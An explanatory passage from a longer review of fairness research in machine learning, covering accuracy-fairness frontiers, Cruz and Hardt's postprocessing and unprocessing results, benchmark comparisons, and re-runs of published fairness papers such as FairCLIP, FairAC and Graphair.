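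Feurer and colleagues compared random forests with linear classifiers on German Credit, with two goals: precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and the true positive rate. They called one algorithm better only if its pessimistic hypervolume was larger than the other's optimistic one. The linear model was ahead after 50 tuning trials, the forest was ahead after 200, and neither was ahead after 500. They also describe the result after 100 trials as undecided, but by their own numbers the forest was ahead, with a pessimistic hypervolume of 0.597 against the linear model's optimistic 0.580. These results come from one split with 200 test rows, so the changes in the lead could be noise. Frontiers that involve a fairness gap are probably even less stable.

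The choice of people in the test set can shift a model's whole accuracy-fairness curve. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) evaluated one model on two test sets from COMPAS and got two different curves, one of which looked clearly worse at accuracies between 62% and 66%.

Taufiq and colleagues therefore use held-out data to calculate a confidence interval for each point on the frontier. They first train one neural network that takes the fairness strength as an extra input, so changing that input traces the whole curve without retraining. The simplest version of the intervals uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives accuracy a margin of √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) for n people and an error probability of α. With 1,000 people and α = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. A rival method counts as worse only if its fairness gap is above the interval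 for its accuracy.

Economists have also developed formal tests. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show how to test whether an existing algorithm has a less discriminatory alternative. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend the approach to data that include outcomes only for selected people, such as a lender's repayment records, which cover only the applicants it approved.

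### Two errors in comparisons with postprocessing

Cruz and Hardt argue that researchers have underrated postprocessing, which sets a separate approval threshold for each group. Hundreds of papers have presented more elaborate methods as improvements on it, but Cruz and Hardt think two common errors confounded those comparisons.

Researchers often hold the methods to different standards of fairness. They usually make postprocessing equalize the error rates exactly, because a simple algorithm exists for that case, while preprocessing and inprocessing methods tend to leave some gap. In an example from Cruz and Hardt's conference slides, a model has an accuracy of 80.1% and an equalized odds gap of 44 points. Using thresholds to reduce the gap to 5 points lowers the accuracy to 79.9%, and eliminating it lowers the accuracy to 77.6%. A rival method with an accuracy of 79% and a gap of 5 points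 would be 1.4 points more accurate than postprocessing that eliminates the gap, but 0.9 points less accurate than postprocessing that also leaves a gap of 5 points.

Researchers also apply fairness methods to different underlying models. Suppose a paper combines its new method with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, but applies postprocessing to logistic regression. The new method may get better results only because gradient boosting makes better predictions.

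### Postprocessing to a chosen gap

To compare methods at the same gap, Cruz and Hardt use a relaxed form of equalized odds. A classifier satisfies it with slack r if, for every pair of groups a and b and for both outcomes y = 0 and y = 1:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y)| ≤ r

Setting r = 0 gives ordinary equalized odds, and setting r = 1 removes the constraint. A classifier's constraint violation is the smallest r for which it satisfies the constraint.

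Postprocessing works on a model's risk score, which estimates how likely a person is to have a positive outcome. It approves people whose score reaches their group's threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the group's true positive rate and its false positive rate. Plotting the two rates for every threshold gives the group's ROC curve.

Suppose the thresholds give both groups a false positive rate of 10%, but true positive rates of 70% in group a and 60% in group b. If no threshold for group b gives a higher true positive rate at that false positive rate, making both rates strictly equal while keeping the false positive rate at 10% requires worse decisions about group a. One way to equalize the rates is to ignore the scores of a random sixth of group a and approve 10% of those people by lottery. The group's false positive rate stays at 10%, and its true positive rate falls to 5/6 ×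 70% + 1/6 × 10%, or 60%. A slack of 0.10 would allow the original 10-point gap, so both groups could keep their thresholds.

For any r, Cruz and Hardt find the most accurate solution with a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The unknowns are the two rates for each group. These rates must be achievable with the group's scores, using lotteries if necessary, and may differ between groups by at most r.

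### Unprocessing

To compare methods that use different underlying models, Cruz and Hardt introduced unprocessing, which removes a model's fairness constraint after training. Unprocessing is postprocessing without a limit on the fairness gap r. It keeps the model's risk scores and uses the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy.

This invented example compares model A, trained only for accuracy, with model B, trained using a mitigation method. Each entry gives accuracy and constraint violation in percentage points.

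| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 82.0%, 30 | 79.0%, 6 |
| After unprocessing | 82.0%, 30 | 81.0%, 27 |
| After postprocessing to a violation of 6 | 80.2%, 6 | 79.2%, 6 |

As trained, neither model is both more accurate and fairer than the other. After unprocessing, when neither model has to be fair, A is more accurate, so it has the better scores. Postprocessing A to B's original fairness violation then gives 80.2% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for B as trained. B looked competitive only because it was the only one trained with a fairness constraint. If B had been more accurate after unprocessing, its scores would have been better, and the best choice would have been to set thresholds on those.

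On the American Community Survey income task, Cruz and Hardt picked A for its accuracy and B for its average of accuracy and fairness, and found the same pattern. They got similar results for several other pairs.

Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model, because training for accuracy tends to produce scores that are calibrated within each group. Among people in a group with a score of 0.7, for example, about 70% have a positive outcome. The best threshold is then the same for every group. It equals the weight given to a false positive divided by the sum of the weights given to a false positive and a false negative, so it is 0.5 if both errors count equally.

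### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt compared 20 combinations of models and methods:

- four ordinary models: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression
- two preprocessing methods, learned fair representations and a correlation remover, each with all four models (eight combinations)
- exponentiated gradient with all four models
- a simpler relative of exponentiated gradient, called grid search reduction, with three of them
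- FairGBM, a version of gradient boosting with fairness constraints

They trained each combination with 50 random hyperparameter settings, which makes 1,000 models per scenario. The 11 scenarios were the five American Community Survey tasks with four racial groups, the same tasks with only the two largest groups, and a medical survey with three groups. The 11,000 models, trained on six datasets, took 20,526 hours of processor time.

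For the census data, they used one split with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They split the medical data by survey panel. The procedure for each scenario was:

1. Train the 1,000 models.
2. Unprocess all of them on the validation data and pick the one with the highest accuracy.
3. Postprocess that single model on the validation data at every level of r, in steps of 0.01.
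4. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on the test data, using bootstrap 95% confidence intervals.

In every scenario, the curve from the single most accurate model dominated or matched all the others within the confidence intervals. The comparison slightly favored the other models, because any of the 1,000 could have beaten the curve by luck on the test data, while the most accurate model had to be chosen beforehand. Postprocessing was also fast, usually taking a few seconds to solve the linear program, while exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

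On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model was gradient boosting combined with a mitigation method, which Cruz and Hardt had then unprocessed. This doesn't show that mitigation methods improve the scores, because 250 of the 300 models based on gradient boosting in each scenario used one, so the most accurate would have used one about five times in six by chance alone. But Cruz and Hardt advise postprocessing the best unconstrained model, and they didn't quite test that on those three tasks.

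In some scenarios, there was also almost no unfairness to correct. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model for the employment and address-change tasks had a fairness violation below one point before any postprocessing.

### The theorem behind the result

Hardt and colleagues had already proved that if the scores are perfect, thresholding them is enough to get the most accurate classifier that satisfies equalized odds. A perfect score, R*, is a person's true probability of a positive outcome given all the features and the group. The classifier needs only R* and the group.

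The proof takes any fair classifier that uses all the features and replaces its decision about each person with the decision it would make about a randomly drawn person with the same R* and group. This doesn't change the share of approvals at any combination of R* and group. Once R* is known, the other features give no further information about the outcome, so the accuracy and every group's error rates stay the same too. The new classifier is therefore just as accurate and fair, but it uses only R* and the group. The argument also covers relaxed equalized odds, because the error rates don't change.

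Real scores are only estimates of R*. Hardt and colleagues proved that, under strict equalized odds, using an estimated score raises the error rate above the best possible one by at most 2√2 × d, where d is the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of the estimated and true scores within any combination of group and outcome. If d is 0.01, the bound is 2.8 percentage points, which is more than the difference between many competing methods. The theorem therefore makes Cruz and Hardt's result plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

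### When postprocessing fails

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives examples where postprocessing does very badly. Suppose half of all people repay their loans, and there are two clues about who will. A person's group matches the outcome 90% of the time, and a feature X matches it 80% of the time. The most accurate classifier uses only the group, so it approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

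Postprocessing can't fix this if it uses only the yes-or-no decisions, because everyone in a group gets the same decision. The only way to equalize the error rates is to approve everyone with the same probability, which gives an accuracy of 50%. A classifier that used X alone would satisfy equalized odds with an accuracy of 80%.

The failure disappears if the model provides probabilities. In the group that usually repays, the probability of repayment is 97% for people with a favorable X and 69% for the rest. In the other group, the figures are 31% and 3%. Setting the approval threshold at 80% for the first group and 20% for the second approves exactly the people with a favorable X, which gives an accuracy of 80%.

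Probabilities don't help if the model is too restricted to use both the group and X. Woodworth and colleagues show that a linear model limited to a single feature would pick the group and ignore X, so the thresholds would have only group information to use. Very strong regularization can have the same effect.

Cruz and Hardt found no such case among their 11,000 models. They suggest that gradient boosting on large tabular datasets produces scores close enough to R*.

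### How far the result extends

Cruz and Hardt tested only five mitigation methods besides postprocessing, partly because few others had ready-to-use code. They left out adversarial training and penalties such as HSIC, and one of those might do better.

Their datasets were also large, and they avoided COMPAS and German Credit because of faults in the data. The smallest dataset, the medical survey with 49,075 rows, had the widest confidence intervals, so a match there is weaker evidence. Scores and thresholds would be less reliable on smaller datasets. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, found that equalized odds postprocessing sometimes made a random forest less fair on new data.

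Using a single split is less of a problem when test sets are as large as those in the census data. However, the bootstrap intervals don't include the variation from retraining, so differences of a few tenths of a point may not be repeatable.

Perhaps the biggest restriction is that thresholds require each person's group at decision time, while methods such as exponentiated gradient can work without it. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) compared the two approaches when no method was given the group. Their postprocessing method, LinearPost, estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group and adjusts the decisions accordingly. They tested it on Adult, COMPAS, American Community Survey income data and online biographies, using five seeds.

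Inprocessing could reach higher accuracy, while postprocessing usually reached smaller gaps, especially on tasks with more than two classes. Cruz and Hardt's conclusion therefore doesn't fully apply to this setting. But some of inprocessing's accuracy advantage on Adult and COMPAS may come from training on more data. Xian and Zhao trained the models for postprocessing on 35% of the data and kept another 35% for adjusting the decisions, while the inprocessing methods trained on all 70%.

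Group thresholds have an advantage when models memorize their training data. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a decision tree on Adult with an inprocessing method from Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit. On the training data, the tree had 100% accuracy and no equal opportunity gap, since a model without errors has no difference in error rates. On the test data, its accuracy fell to 81% and its gap rose to 8.8 points. Group thresholds chosen on validation data gave the same test accuracy and a gap of 1.1 points. Neural networks for images and text also often memorize their training data, and Delaney and colleagues extended group thresholds to these networks, using a second classifier to guess the group where necessary.

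Woodworth and colleagues recommended combining a fairness constraint during training with postprocessing. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tried such a combination on two tabular datasets. The combination helped slightly in some cases, but its results usually fell between those of the two methods used alone.

Another 2026 benchmark, *Where to Intervene?*, trained classifiers on artificial records generated with a privacy guarantee for the people in the original data. Inprocessing reduced the gaps less than preprocessing or postprocessing did. Exponentiated gradient was the only inprocessing method that consistently helped.

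### Matching the comparison to the task

Even at equal accuracy and an equal gap, two methods may not be interchangeable. Defrance and colleagues list four differences that make methods hard to compare:

- **Point of intervention.** Preprocessing requires access to the training data, which somebody who buys a finished model doesn't have.
- **Groups.** Some methods handle only two groups. Others handle several attributes, either separately (a gap by sex and a gap by race) or in combination (Black women, white men and so on).
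- **Fairness definition.** A method designed for demographic parity is at a disadvantage if the comparison uses equal opportunity.
- **Output.** Some methods produce yes-or-no decisions, called hard predictions, and others produce scores, called soft predictions.

The ABCFair benchmark has three components, one for each part of the experiment. The first loads the data and provides the groups in each format. The second applies the mitigation method before, during or after training a neural network. The third measures the results for every combination of groups, fairness definition and output type. Users can then look up the combination that fits their task.

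Defrance and colleagues tested ten methods on six datasets, using five seeds with a new split for each. They report the best performance each method reached at any fairness strength that kept the violation below a cap, rather than a frontier. These are some of the results for predicting public health insurance, with two groups and demographic parity. The violation is the largest relative deviation of a group's positive rate from the overall positive rate. For soft predictions, the average score replaces the positive rate.

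| Method | Hard: accuracy (%), cap 0.01 | Hard: accuracy (%), cap 0.05 | Soft: AUROC (%), cap 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Parity (Cruz and Hardt's postprocessing) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 69.5 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 49.6 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
| Prejudice Remover | none | 78.9 | 81.2 |
| Fairret KLproj (a penalty during training) | none | 78.5 | 81.1 |
| Prevalence Sampling (preprocessing) | none | 78.8 | none |

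"None" means that no tested fairness strength met the cap. The unconstrained network had 78.8% accuracy with a hard violation of 0.11, and 81.2% AUROC with a soft violation of 0.046. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person with a negative one.

For hard predictions, Error Parity met the strictest cap without losing any accuracy. This result supports Cruz and Hardt's conclusion and comes from a different group's benchmark, which used neural networks instead of gradient boosting. For soft predictions, Error Parity was among the worst methods.

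Error Parity's AUROC is probably low because the method turns scores into yes-or-no decisions, not because it enforces fairness. Measuring AUROC on those decisions discards the ranking among the people who were approved and among those who were refused. The AUROC was only 69.6% even with a cap of 0.05, which the unconstrained network met without correction. Error Parity is unsuitable for users who need scores, but its low AUROC doesn't measure how well it trades accuracy for fairness in decisions.

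The results for exponentiated gradient are harder to explain. It lost more than six points of accuracy even when violations were capped at 0.10, which is close to the unconstrained network's violation. Yet Cruz and Hardt found it was one of the best inprocessing methods on the same census tasks. The underlying model or the implementation may be responsible. Defrance and colleagues also chose the network's settings for the unconstrained baseline and kept them for every method, which may have put some at a disadvantage.

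The unconstrained network's soft demographic parity violation depended on how people were grouped. It was 0.046 with two groups, 0.17 with several attributes measured separately, and 0.48 with combinations of those attributes. A method that meets a cap of 0.05 for two groups may therefore leave much larger gaps between smaller groups. Preprocessing methods had particular difficulty reaching very low violations.

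ABCFair also includes a dataset of 856 students with two sets of labels: whether each student actually succeeded, and whether people who saw some of the student's details guessed that the student would. Defrance and colleagues trained the models on the guesses, which they assumed to be more biased. When they measured accuracy against the guesses, fairer models were less accurate, as usual. When they measured it against the actual outcomes, fairer models were more accurate, and the methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse. One small dataset can't show how common this reversal is. But if the labels are biased, a researcher who uses the frontier to rank methods may get the order wrong, however many splits they use.

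## What happened when published fairness papers were re-run

Few researchers have re-run published fairness papers, partly because few papers come with working code. The most direct evidence is in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), for which Qian, Pham and colleagues searched 24,186 papers from seven conferences between 2016 and 2020. They found 32 about the fairness of deep learning. Only 4 of the 32 had working code, and only 11 evaluated their methods using several identical training runs.

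### Sixteen runs with one seed

The four papers with working code contained 22 mitigation methods and five unconstrained baselines, all for classifying images. Qian and colleagues trained each of these 27 versions 16 times, for 432 models in total, and scored every model on seven fairness measures. The 16 runs of each version used the same code, data, split, settings, hardware and seed, so they could differ only in how the software carried out the calculations, such as the order in which the GPU added numbers.

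This table shows the difference between the highest and lowest of the 16 results for four of the versions, in percentage points. Bias amplification measures how much more strongly a model's predictions link a class to a group than the data do.

| Version | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty, celebrity photographs | 12.6 | 7.2 | 11.6 |
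| Gradient reversal, small photographs of objects | 1.7 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Baseline, everyday scenes | under 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Adversarial training, everyday scenes | 0.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

These are overall scores, which average a measure over all the classes a model predicts. The largest difference between runs in any overall score was 12.6 points, from a gap of 27.3 to one of 39.9. A range depends on the two most extreme runs, so it exaggerates how much a typical run varies. The standard deviation for the same method was 2.9 points, still larger than many of the differences that fairness papers report.

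The demographic parity gap for everyday scenes barely changed, probably because it is an average over many kinds of object. Results for individual objects varied much more. For at least one object, normalized disparate impact, which compares the groups' positive rates as a ratio, was 0% in one run and 100% in another. A score of 100% means that one group got no positive predictions, which can easily happen with a rare object. Two identical runs of one published method scored 17.9% and 20.4% on this measure, on either side of the 20% limit used in a US legal case.

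### A gain in one run and a loss on average

Gradient reversal is a form of adversarial training. In this test, the network learns to recognize objects, and the group is whether the picture is in color or grayscale. One run of gradient reversal had a bias amplification of 6.1%, and one run of the baseline had 7.8%. A paper that compared only these two runs would have reported a gain. Over all 16 runs, gradient reversal averaged 8.7% and the baseline 7.4%, so the method made the model less fair (p = 0.001).

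That pair of runs is unusually favorable. The standard deviation for gradient reversal was 1.3 points, so 6.1% is two standard deviations below its average. If its results are roughly normal, about one run in six would score below the baseline's average. Somebody who ran each version once would usually find gradient reversal worse than the baseline, but would have a considerable chance of finding it better. The paper whose code Qian and colleagues used included gradient reversal as an existing method, so the example doesn't overturn a claim about a new method.

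Comparing 22 methods with their baselines on seven measures gives 154 comparisons. In 14 of them, the method was worse on average, but at least one of its runs beat at least one run of the baseline. With 16 runs each, there are 256 possible pairs, and one misleading pair is enough to put a comparison among the 14. In those 14, comparing single runs could make the worse method look better, but the chance that it would is lower than the count suggests. In 120 of the 154 comparisons, the two sets of results didn't overlap, so any pair of runs would have correctly shown which did better on average.

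These figures include only the variation that remains when the seed is fixed. New seeds and new splits would add more.

### What the improvements cost

The methods reduced the measured bias in 103 of the 154 comparisons. Qian and colleagues found at least one drawback in 70 of those 103. Accuracy fell in 54, the fairness result became more variable in 36, and accuracy became more variable in 15. But RBA, which corrects a model's predictions after training, reduced bias on all seven measures without losing accuracy or adding variability.

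The number of costs is hard to interpret because each model has one accuracy but seven fairness scores, so one method that loses accuracy can add up to seven to the count. Qian and colleagues also adjusted each method's fairness results for their average before comparing how much they varied. Suppose a method reduces a gap from 20 ± 1 points to 5 ± 0.5. The standard deviation halves in percentage points but doubles as a share of the average, from 5% to 10%, so the test could show an increase in variability. Someone who needs the gap to stay below a fixed limit would still be better off with the second result.

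The figures of 14 out of 154 and 70 out of 103 are not failure rates for papers either. Each method aimed to improve one of the seven measures, so about six in seven comparisons test a method against a goal its inventors had not set. For example, two of the methods for celebrity photographs reduced the false positive rate gap they targeted but increased bias amplification. In all, 15 of the 22 methods made at least one measure worse. The methods are also not independent of one another, since ten of them are variants of two ideas, rebalancing the training data and adversarial training, on two datasets.

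### Deterministic training

PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main deep learning libraries, have deterministic modes meant to make repeated runs identical. In 2021, Qian and colleagues found that these modes could not remove the variation they had measured. By 2024, researchers could make training repeatable on one type of GPU, but not across different types.

Repeatable training makes a published number easier to check, but it doesn't make the number more typical of the method. If a deterministic run of gradient reversal happened to score 6.1%, everyone who repeated it exactly on the same type of GPU would also get 6.1%, and the method would look better than its baseline, even though another seed might give 8.7%.

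### Three papers, claim by claim

Other teams have each tested all the claims of a single paper. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues, 2025) re-ran a method for medical images. The other two re-runs concern graphs, which are datasets that record connections between people, such as friendships on a social network. *Reproducibility study of FairAC* (de Jong, Meijer and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that fills in missing information about people in a graph. *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations* (Nijdam, Sprott and colleagues, 2024) tested Graphair, which alters a graph so that a model learns less about people's groups from it.

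| Method | How the team re-ran it | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairCLIP | original code with one fault corrected, and a version rewritten to match the paper; three runs | the original model favors some groups, and further training helps | weak support |
| | | the fairness penalty improves both performance and fairness | no support |
| FairAC | original code, reorganized; three seeds from the authors | it corrects unfairness in people's attributes and in their connections | held |
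| | | it works for many tasks | only partly tested |
| | | it is fairer than its rivals at similar accuracy | held |
| | | it works when many attributes are missing | held |
| | | it needs adversarial training to be fair | mostly held |
| Graphair | a later version of the code with complete seeding; much longer training on two datasets | it consistently outperforms its rivals | partly held |
| | | both of its components reduce the gap | held |
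| | | it produces fairer graphs | held |

### FairCLIP

CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text. To diagnose glaucoma with it, a researcher compares an eye scan with a phrase describing glaucoma and another describing its absence, and picks the better match. FairCLIP, by Luo and colleagues, trains CLIP further on 7,000 eye scans with clinical notes. It adds a penalty that is large when the distribution of one group's match scores differs from that of all patients in a training batch.

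Bakker and colleagues found that the code rescaled each group's scores before comparing them, which the paper didn't mention, and used a different formula for the match score than the paper did. The code also chose the best version of the model by its results on the test data, which is bad practice. Bakker and colleagues corrected this in all their experiments. They then tested two versions of the code, one that kept the other two differences and one that followed the paper's formulas.

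Without the penalty, further training gave CLIP an AUROC of 70.1% ± 1.6. The table shows what the penalty changed, with demographic parity gaps in percentage points and standard deviations over three runs:

| Penalty for | AUROC, original code (%) | AUROC, rewritten code (%) | Gap without penalty | Gap, original code | Gap, rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 66.3 ± 1.6 | 59.5 ± 4.8 | 8.8 ± 5.7 | 11.8 ± 6.8 | 12.6 ± 11.0 |
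| Gender | 65.7 ± 2.0 | 70.0 ± 1.9 | 3.0 ± 3.1 | 5.7 ± 1.2 | 1.6 ± 2.1 |
| Ethnicity | 65.3 ± 4.2 | 62.2 ± 9.5 | 11.4 ± 4.9 | 5.5 ± 5.5 | 5.4 ± 3.5 |
| Language | 64.2 ± 1.6 | 71.0 ± 2.0 | 7.4 ± 6.1 | 5.3 ± 5.0 | 10.2 ± 6.9 |

With the original code, the penalty lowered the AUROC by four to six points for every attribute. Those losses are between 1.9 and 4.5 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence against the claim that FairCLIP improves performance. The evidence about fairness is much weaker. The largest change in the table for the original code, from 11.4 to 5.5 points for ethnicity, is only about 1.4 standard errors. Three runs are too few to show whether the penalty made the model fairer, less fair or neither, so the claim that FairCLIP improves fairness is unsupported rather than refuted.

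The small groups add to the noise. About 96% of the patients are non-Hispanic and 97% prefer English, so a test set of 2,000 has roughly 84 Hispanic patients and 54 who prefer another language.

The rewritten code did best on gender, where it roughly matched the model without the penalty. Bakker and colleagues had tuned it for gender and used the same settings for the other attributes, so its poor results on race and ethnicity may be partly due to a lack of tuning. Results with a larger version of CLIP were also mixed, and the standard deviations were often larger than the differences.

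The penalty made groups' match scores more similar, as intended. In the original code, it reduced the distance between Black patients' scores and everyone's from about 12,000 to 31, on a scale with no natural unit. But models with smaller distances did not reliably have smaller fairness gaps, so making the scores similar is apparently not enough to make the diagnoses fair. The model with a penalty for language even had a smaller racial gap, 6.8 points, than the one with a penalty for race.

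It's unclear how much of the original result came from choosing models on the test data. If Luo and colleagues also chose the model without the penalty this way, both models' results would have been inflated. FairCLIP could have gained more because it also has a penalty strength to tune. Bakker and colleagues found that the settings Luo and colleagues published did better than those from their own search, and suggest that selection on the test data may explain this. They wrote to Luo and colleagues about their results but got no reply.

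### FairAC

De Jong and colleagues got results close to those Guo, Chu and Li had published, but only with their help. The paper reported three runs, but the scripts contained one seed, so Guo, Chu and Li supplied the seeds (40, 41 and 42) on request. Many settings appeared only in the code, including a preliminary training phase of 200 rounds. The code for two comparison methods was missing, so de Jong and colleagues adapted it from another project. They copied the results for five other comparison methods from the original paper without re-running them.

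On the larger of two datasets from Pokec, a Slovak social network, FairAC had a 0.6-point demographic parity gap between regions. The gap was 1.7 points for an ordinary graph network with about the same accuracy, and 1.6 points for FairGNN, a rival fairness method whose accuracy was almost three points higher. The ranking by fairness matches the original paper's.

FairAC's method of choosing models makes the gaps look smaller than they are, and the re-run used the same method. During training, the code evaluates the model every 200 rounds and reports the version with the smallest gap among those with an accuracy of at least 65% and an AUROC of at least 69%. De Jong and colleagues describe no separate validation data for this choice.

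Results on a dataset of 403 basketball players, about 100 of whom are used for evaluation, suggest how strong the effect is. Even if those 100 were split into two equal groups and the classifier were perfectly fair, with half of its predictions positive, the measured gap between the groups would have a standard error of 10 points and average 8 points in absolute size. The reported gaps are 0.09 points for FairAC and 0.14 for the ordinary network. Gaps that small are very unlikely unless the code picked the smallest of many. A reproduction with the same code and seeds can't reveal this kind of problem, because it repeats the selection.

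When De Jong and colleagues changed the protected attribute from region to gender, FairAC still had a gap below one point. With age, its gap rose to 27.5 points, compared with 24.7 for the ordinary network. They explain that age is an important feature for the prediction, so a model could hardly reach the required accuracy without it. Lowering the accuracy requirement to 60% and the AUROC requirement to 64% reduced FairAC's gap to 17.1 points.

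The claim about adversarial training had an exception. When only 10% of people had missing attributes, a version of FairAC without adversarial training was slightly fairer than the full method, though the difference was within the standard deviations.

### Graphair

Nijdam and colleagues could not at first match the results that Ling and colleagues reported for Graphair. Ling and colleagues answered their questions about unstated settings and a bug in the code, and advised them to train for 10,000 epochs on the two Pokec datasets instead of the 500 reported in the paper. Nijdam and colleagues confirmed that 500 epochs gave worse accuracy and fairness. They also found that some operations in the code had no fixed seed.

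| Dataset | Published accuracy (%) and gap | Re-run accuracy (%) and gap |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 69.4, 2.6 | 68.5, 1.3 |
| Pokec, first region set | 67.4, 2.0 | 65.8, 0.7 |
| Pokec, second region set | 68.2, 2.1 | 65.2, 1.3 |

The re-run models are fairer but less accurate on all three datasets. On the second Pokec set, accuracy fell by almost three points, while standard deviations were below 0.1, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the drop. The longer training or the different version of the code probably moved Graphair to another point on its trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

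It is hard to say whether Graphair still outperforms its rivals, because Nijdam and colleagues retrained only Graphair and took the rivals' results from the original paper. On the second Pokec set, Graphair had the smallest fairness gap but also the lowest accuracy in the table, at 65.2%. They call the claim partly reproducible, which seems right.

The claims about how Graphair works held up better. The method hides some of the information about each person and changes some of the connections between people. The gap for basketball players rose from 1.3 to 10.7 points without the hiding, and to 3.0 points without the changes to connections. Both components therefore reduce the gap, but changing the connections also lowered accuracy by about four points.

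### Fair recommendation under one protocol

*Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, 2022) re-ran methods meant to make recommendations equally good for different groups of users. Boratto and colleagues collected 15 methods from leading conferences and journals and got 8 to run. The original papers had used different data, splits and measures, and had mostly compared their method only with using no fairness method. Boratto and colleagues tested all 8 on the same movie data (6,040 users) and music data (268 users), and tuned every recommender by grid search both with and without the fairness method.

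The methods rarely made recommendations much worse, but only a few of them reduced unfairness substantially. Four of the eight methods produce ranked lists, and Boratto and colleagues applied them to ten recommenders in total. Their tables show how often the difference in quality between two groups shrank:

| Data and groups | Recommenders with a smaller gap |
|---|---|
| Movies, by gender | 9 of 10 |
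| Movies, by age | 8 of 10 |
| Music, by gender | 8 of 10 |
| Music, by age | 0 of 10 |

The gap typically shrank by about a quarter for movies and gender, but every gap grew for music and age. The ten results aren't independent because all the recommenders served the same 268 people, so an unusual sample could have affected them all. Several of the gaps were also too small to be statistically significant. Still, a paper that tested its method only on movies and gender could truthfully report a gain that does not carry over to the other dataset.

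Some methods also succeeded by one definition of fairness and failed by another. Kamishima and colleagues designed their method to make predicted ratings independent of a user's group. On the movie data, it reduced the measured dependence on age from 0.084 to as little as 0.018. For gender, the difference in prediction error between groups grew from 0.029 to at least 0.046. It would be unfair to count this larger error gap as a failed reproduction, because the method did what it was designed to do. Two other methods were originally meant for groups defined by users' behavior, such as how active they are, rather than by gender or age.

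### Missing code

Boratto and colleagues report a reproducibility rate of 53% because eight of the 15 methods worked, but this is the share of methods with usable code, which took considerable effort to obtain. By their descriptions, only two of the eight papers linked to complete code, so anyone who relied on the links alone could have run 2 of the 15 methods. For the other six, the team found code elsewhere or wrote to the authors.

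Rates like these depend on what counts as available. Hort and colleagues found code for 56% of the publications in their survey, but they did not require that it run. Qian and colleagues counted only packages that worked, and found them for 4 of 32 papers (13%). They also looked only at deep learning papers up to 2020, which may have been worse than later ones at providing working code.

Theoretical papers may be the hardest to check. Cooper and colleagues, who measured how often models disagree about the same person, had also planned to reproduce the experiments in many well-cited papers that focus on theory. They report that they could rarely do so because the code was "almost always unavailable", and they dropped reproducibility as a goal. They give no list or count, so the failure rate is unknown. They argue that past claims about how unfair the baselines were need retesting, since the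 reported gains are measured from those baselines.

*Reproducibility Project*, by TomFrederik, reimplements adversarially reweighted learning, a method that doesn't require data on which group each person belongs to. It includes the published results for comparison and a notebook that reproduces all of the project's own results except the grid search. Leaving out the search saves hours of computing, but it means most users won't check the tuning themselves.

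Limited computing power can force researchers to change the experiment they are re-running. *[Re] An Implementation of Fair Robust Learning*, a report in the format of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, describes a re-run of a method for making a classifier equally resistant to manipulated images in every class. The author used a free online service, so chose a much smaller model and dataset. Matching results would suggest that the method works more widely, but a mismatch would be only weak evidence against the original result.

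### How the re-run papers came to be chosen

The re-run papers are not a random sample. Qian et al. and Boratto et al. searched the literature systematically but could re-run only papers with working code. The three teams that each tested a single paper were all at the University of Amsterdam. Many of their members were students, who probably looked for recent papers with public code that they could run in a few weeks. Their re-runs took from about 46 GPU hours for FairAC to 990 for FairCLIP.

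Choosing papers with public code probably makes the literature look more reliable than it is, because authors who share their code may also be more careful. Other biases could make it look less reliable than it is, as teams might pick papers whose results look too good, and a failed reproduction may be more interesting to publish than a successful one. The overall effect is unknown.

### Undocumented data preparation

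Even with the method's code, a re-run can give different numbers if the data differ. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments from 142 publications, counting each use of a dataset in a publication as one experiment. They searched the papers, appendices and any source code they could find for the attributes treated as protected. For 47 experiments, about one in six, they didn't find enough information even for an educated guess, so other researchers can't know which groups the reported gap compares.

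Simson and colleagues also criticize how researchers handle small groups. Many methods accept only two groups, so researchers delete everyone else or combine several minorities into one. The COMPAS data show how much this can matter. The version with 6,172 rows contains 3,175 Black defendants, 2,103 white defendants and 894 others, and the version with 5,278 rows leaves out the 894. Suppose a classifier predicts rearrest for 60% of the Black defendants, 40% of the white defendants and 35% of the others. The demographic parity gap then depends on what happens to the others:

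| Treatment of the 894 other defendants | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Remove them | 20.0 |
| Combine them with the white defendants | 21.5 |
| Combine them with the Black defendants | 14.5 |
| Keep them as a third group and report the largest gap | 25.0 |

The classifier makes the same decisions in every row. If a paper reports 14.5 points without saying how it formed the groups, someone who removes the 894 defendants will get 20.0 and may conclude that the result doesn't reproduce. How the groups are formed also changes the training data, so in practice the classifier would differ too.

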